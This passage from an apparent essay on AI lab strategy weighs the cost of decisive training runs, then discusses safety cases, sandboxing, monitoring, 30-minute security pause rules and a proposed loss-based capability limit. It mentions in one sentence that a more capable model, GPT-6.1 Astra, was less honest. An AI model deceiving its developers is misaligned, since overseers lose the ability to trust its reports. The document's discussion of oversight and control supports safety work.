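The person who makes the final decision shouldn't have proposed the run or stand to gain from it. One person is enough for the scientific decision. If three reviewers could each veto a run, and each independently rejected 10% of good ideas, together they would block 27% of those ideas.

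### How many decisive runs to pay for

A positive average gain does little to protect a laboratory that can afford only one attempt. The basic $50 million run fails 70% of the time. Two independent runs have a 51% chance of at least one success, and five have an 83% chance. After the accurate pilot, a single run has a 66% chance of success, and two have an 88% chance of at least one. A laboratory should therefore keep enough of its budget to try again if the first run fails for a reason it can fix.

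Large runs also displace small ones. For $50 million, a laboratory could run the earlier funnel of 1,000 bets about 240 times. It would exhaust the easy ideas long before that, but a decisive run still has to achieve a lot to be worth more than the small runs it displaces.

Several ideas often compete for one run. Suppose each idea has the same 30% chance of success, and the laboratory can test each one with the accurate $5 million pilot. It then does the full run with one idea that passes, or skips the run if they all fail.

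| Rivals available | Chance that at least one passes | Average gain, all pilots at once | Average gain, one pilot at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | $28.5 million | $28.5 million |
| 2 | 65% | $43.3 million | $45.3 million |
| 3 | 79% | $49.9 million | $55.2 million |
| 4 | 88% | $51.8 million | $61.1 million |
| 5 | 93% | $50.9 million | $64.5 million |

If all the pilots run at once, the fifth costs more than it adds. Running them one at a time is better because the laboratory can stop at the first one that passes, but it takes longer, and leaving the cluster idle in the meantime could easily cancel out the savings.

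These figures assume that the rivals succeed or fail independently. Four optimizers that all depend on the same untested assumption are closer to one rival than to four. When two ideas pass, the laboratory should compare their average gains rather than their chances of success. If a run costs $50 million, a 60% chance of $100 million gives an average gain of $10 million, while a 30% chance of $300 million gives $40 million. If the difference is smaller than the uncertainty in the forecasts, the better choice is the run whose failure would be more informative.

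### Safety cases before training

A run can be an excellent investment and still be unsafe. Whether its risk of harm is acceptable needs a separate decision, partly because much of the harm may fall on people who gain nothing from the run.

Other industries with dangerous technology use safety cases for this purpose. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define them as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation earlier, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration because each new level of capability adds complexity that makes them harder to write than in aviation or nuclear power.

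The guidelines say several senior managers should review the safety case and each should be able to veto the run, according to a Chinese press account, IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The managers in charge of the run would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. Multiple vetoes block too many good ideas when reviewers are judging scientific merit, but they make sense here because wrongly approving a dangerous run may be far worse than delaying a safe one. However, the reviewers all work for the company that wants the run, so they are less independent than DARPA's evaluation team.

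OpenAI had already used something like a ladder for safety. In August 2026, it kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it used smaller runs to study the model's behaviour and test its safeguards. But safety results may carry over to larger runs even less reliably than performance results. A more capable model can be less honest, as GPT-6.1 Astra was, and nobody can test a small model for misuse of an ability it doesn't have.

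A safety case for a decisive run therefore has to depend more on containment than on predictions of good behaviour. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes this approach. During training, when the company is less sure of a model's alignment, it relies heavily on sandboxes and monitoring and allows no live internet access. It also requires a safety review before a model advances to the next stage.

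The run also needs a stopping rule for safety. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes one in which staff are expected to pause the activity when an alert suggests a serious security violation, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. A $50 million run that lasts 60 days uses about $35,000 of compute an hour, so an unnecessary half-hour pause would cost about $17,000. Three such pauses a week would add less than 1% to the cost of the run. Monitoring costs more. OpenAI estimates that it adds 20% to the inference compute it covers.

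In November, Pachocki proposed that all developers agree not to exceed a certain level of capability, measured partly by loss, until they could monitor their models better. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders adopted the idea and pointed to the competitive disadvantage of pausing alone. Loss is a practical limit because a laboratory can forecast it before paying for the run.

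A limit on loss would miss the runs that OpenAI's September guidelines cover. According to Mint's *What is perplexity metric*, Pachocki acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases a model's abilities without reducing its loss. A reinforcement learning run that teaches a model to reason better could therefore make it much more dangerous without changing its measured loss. Such a run should stay on hold until its own safety case passes, however valuable the run is forecast to be.
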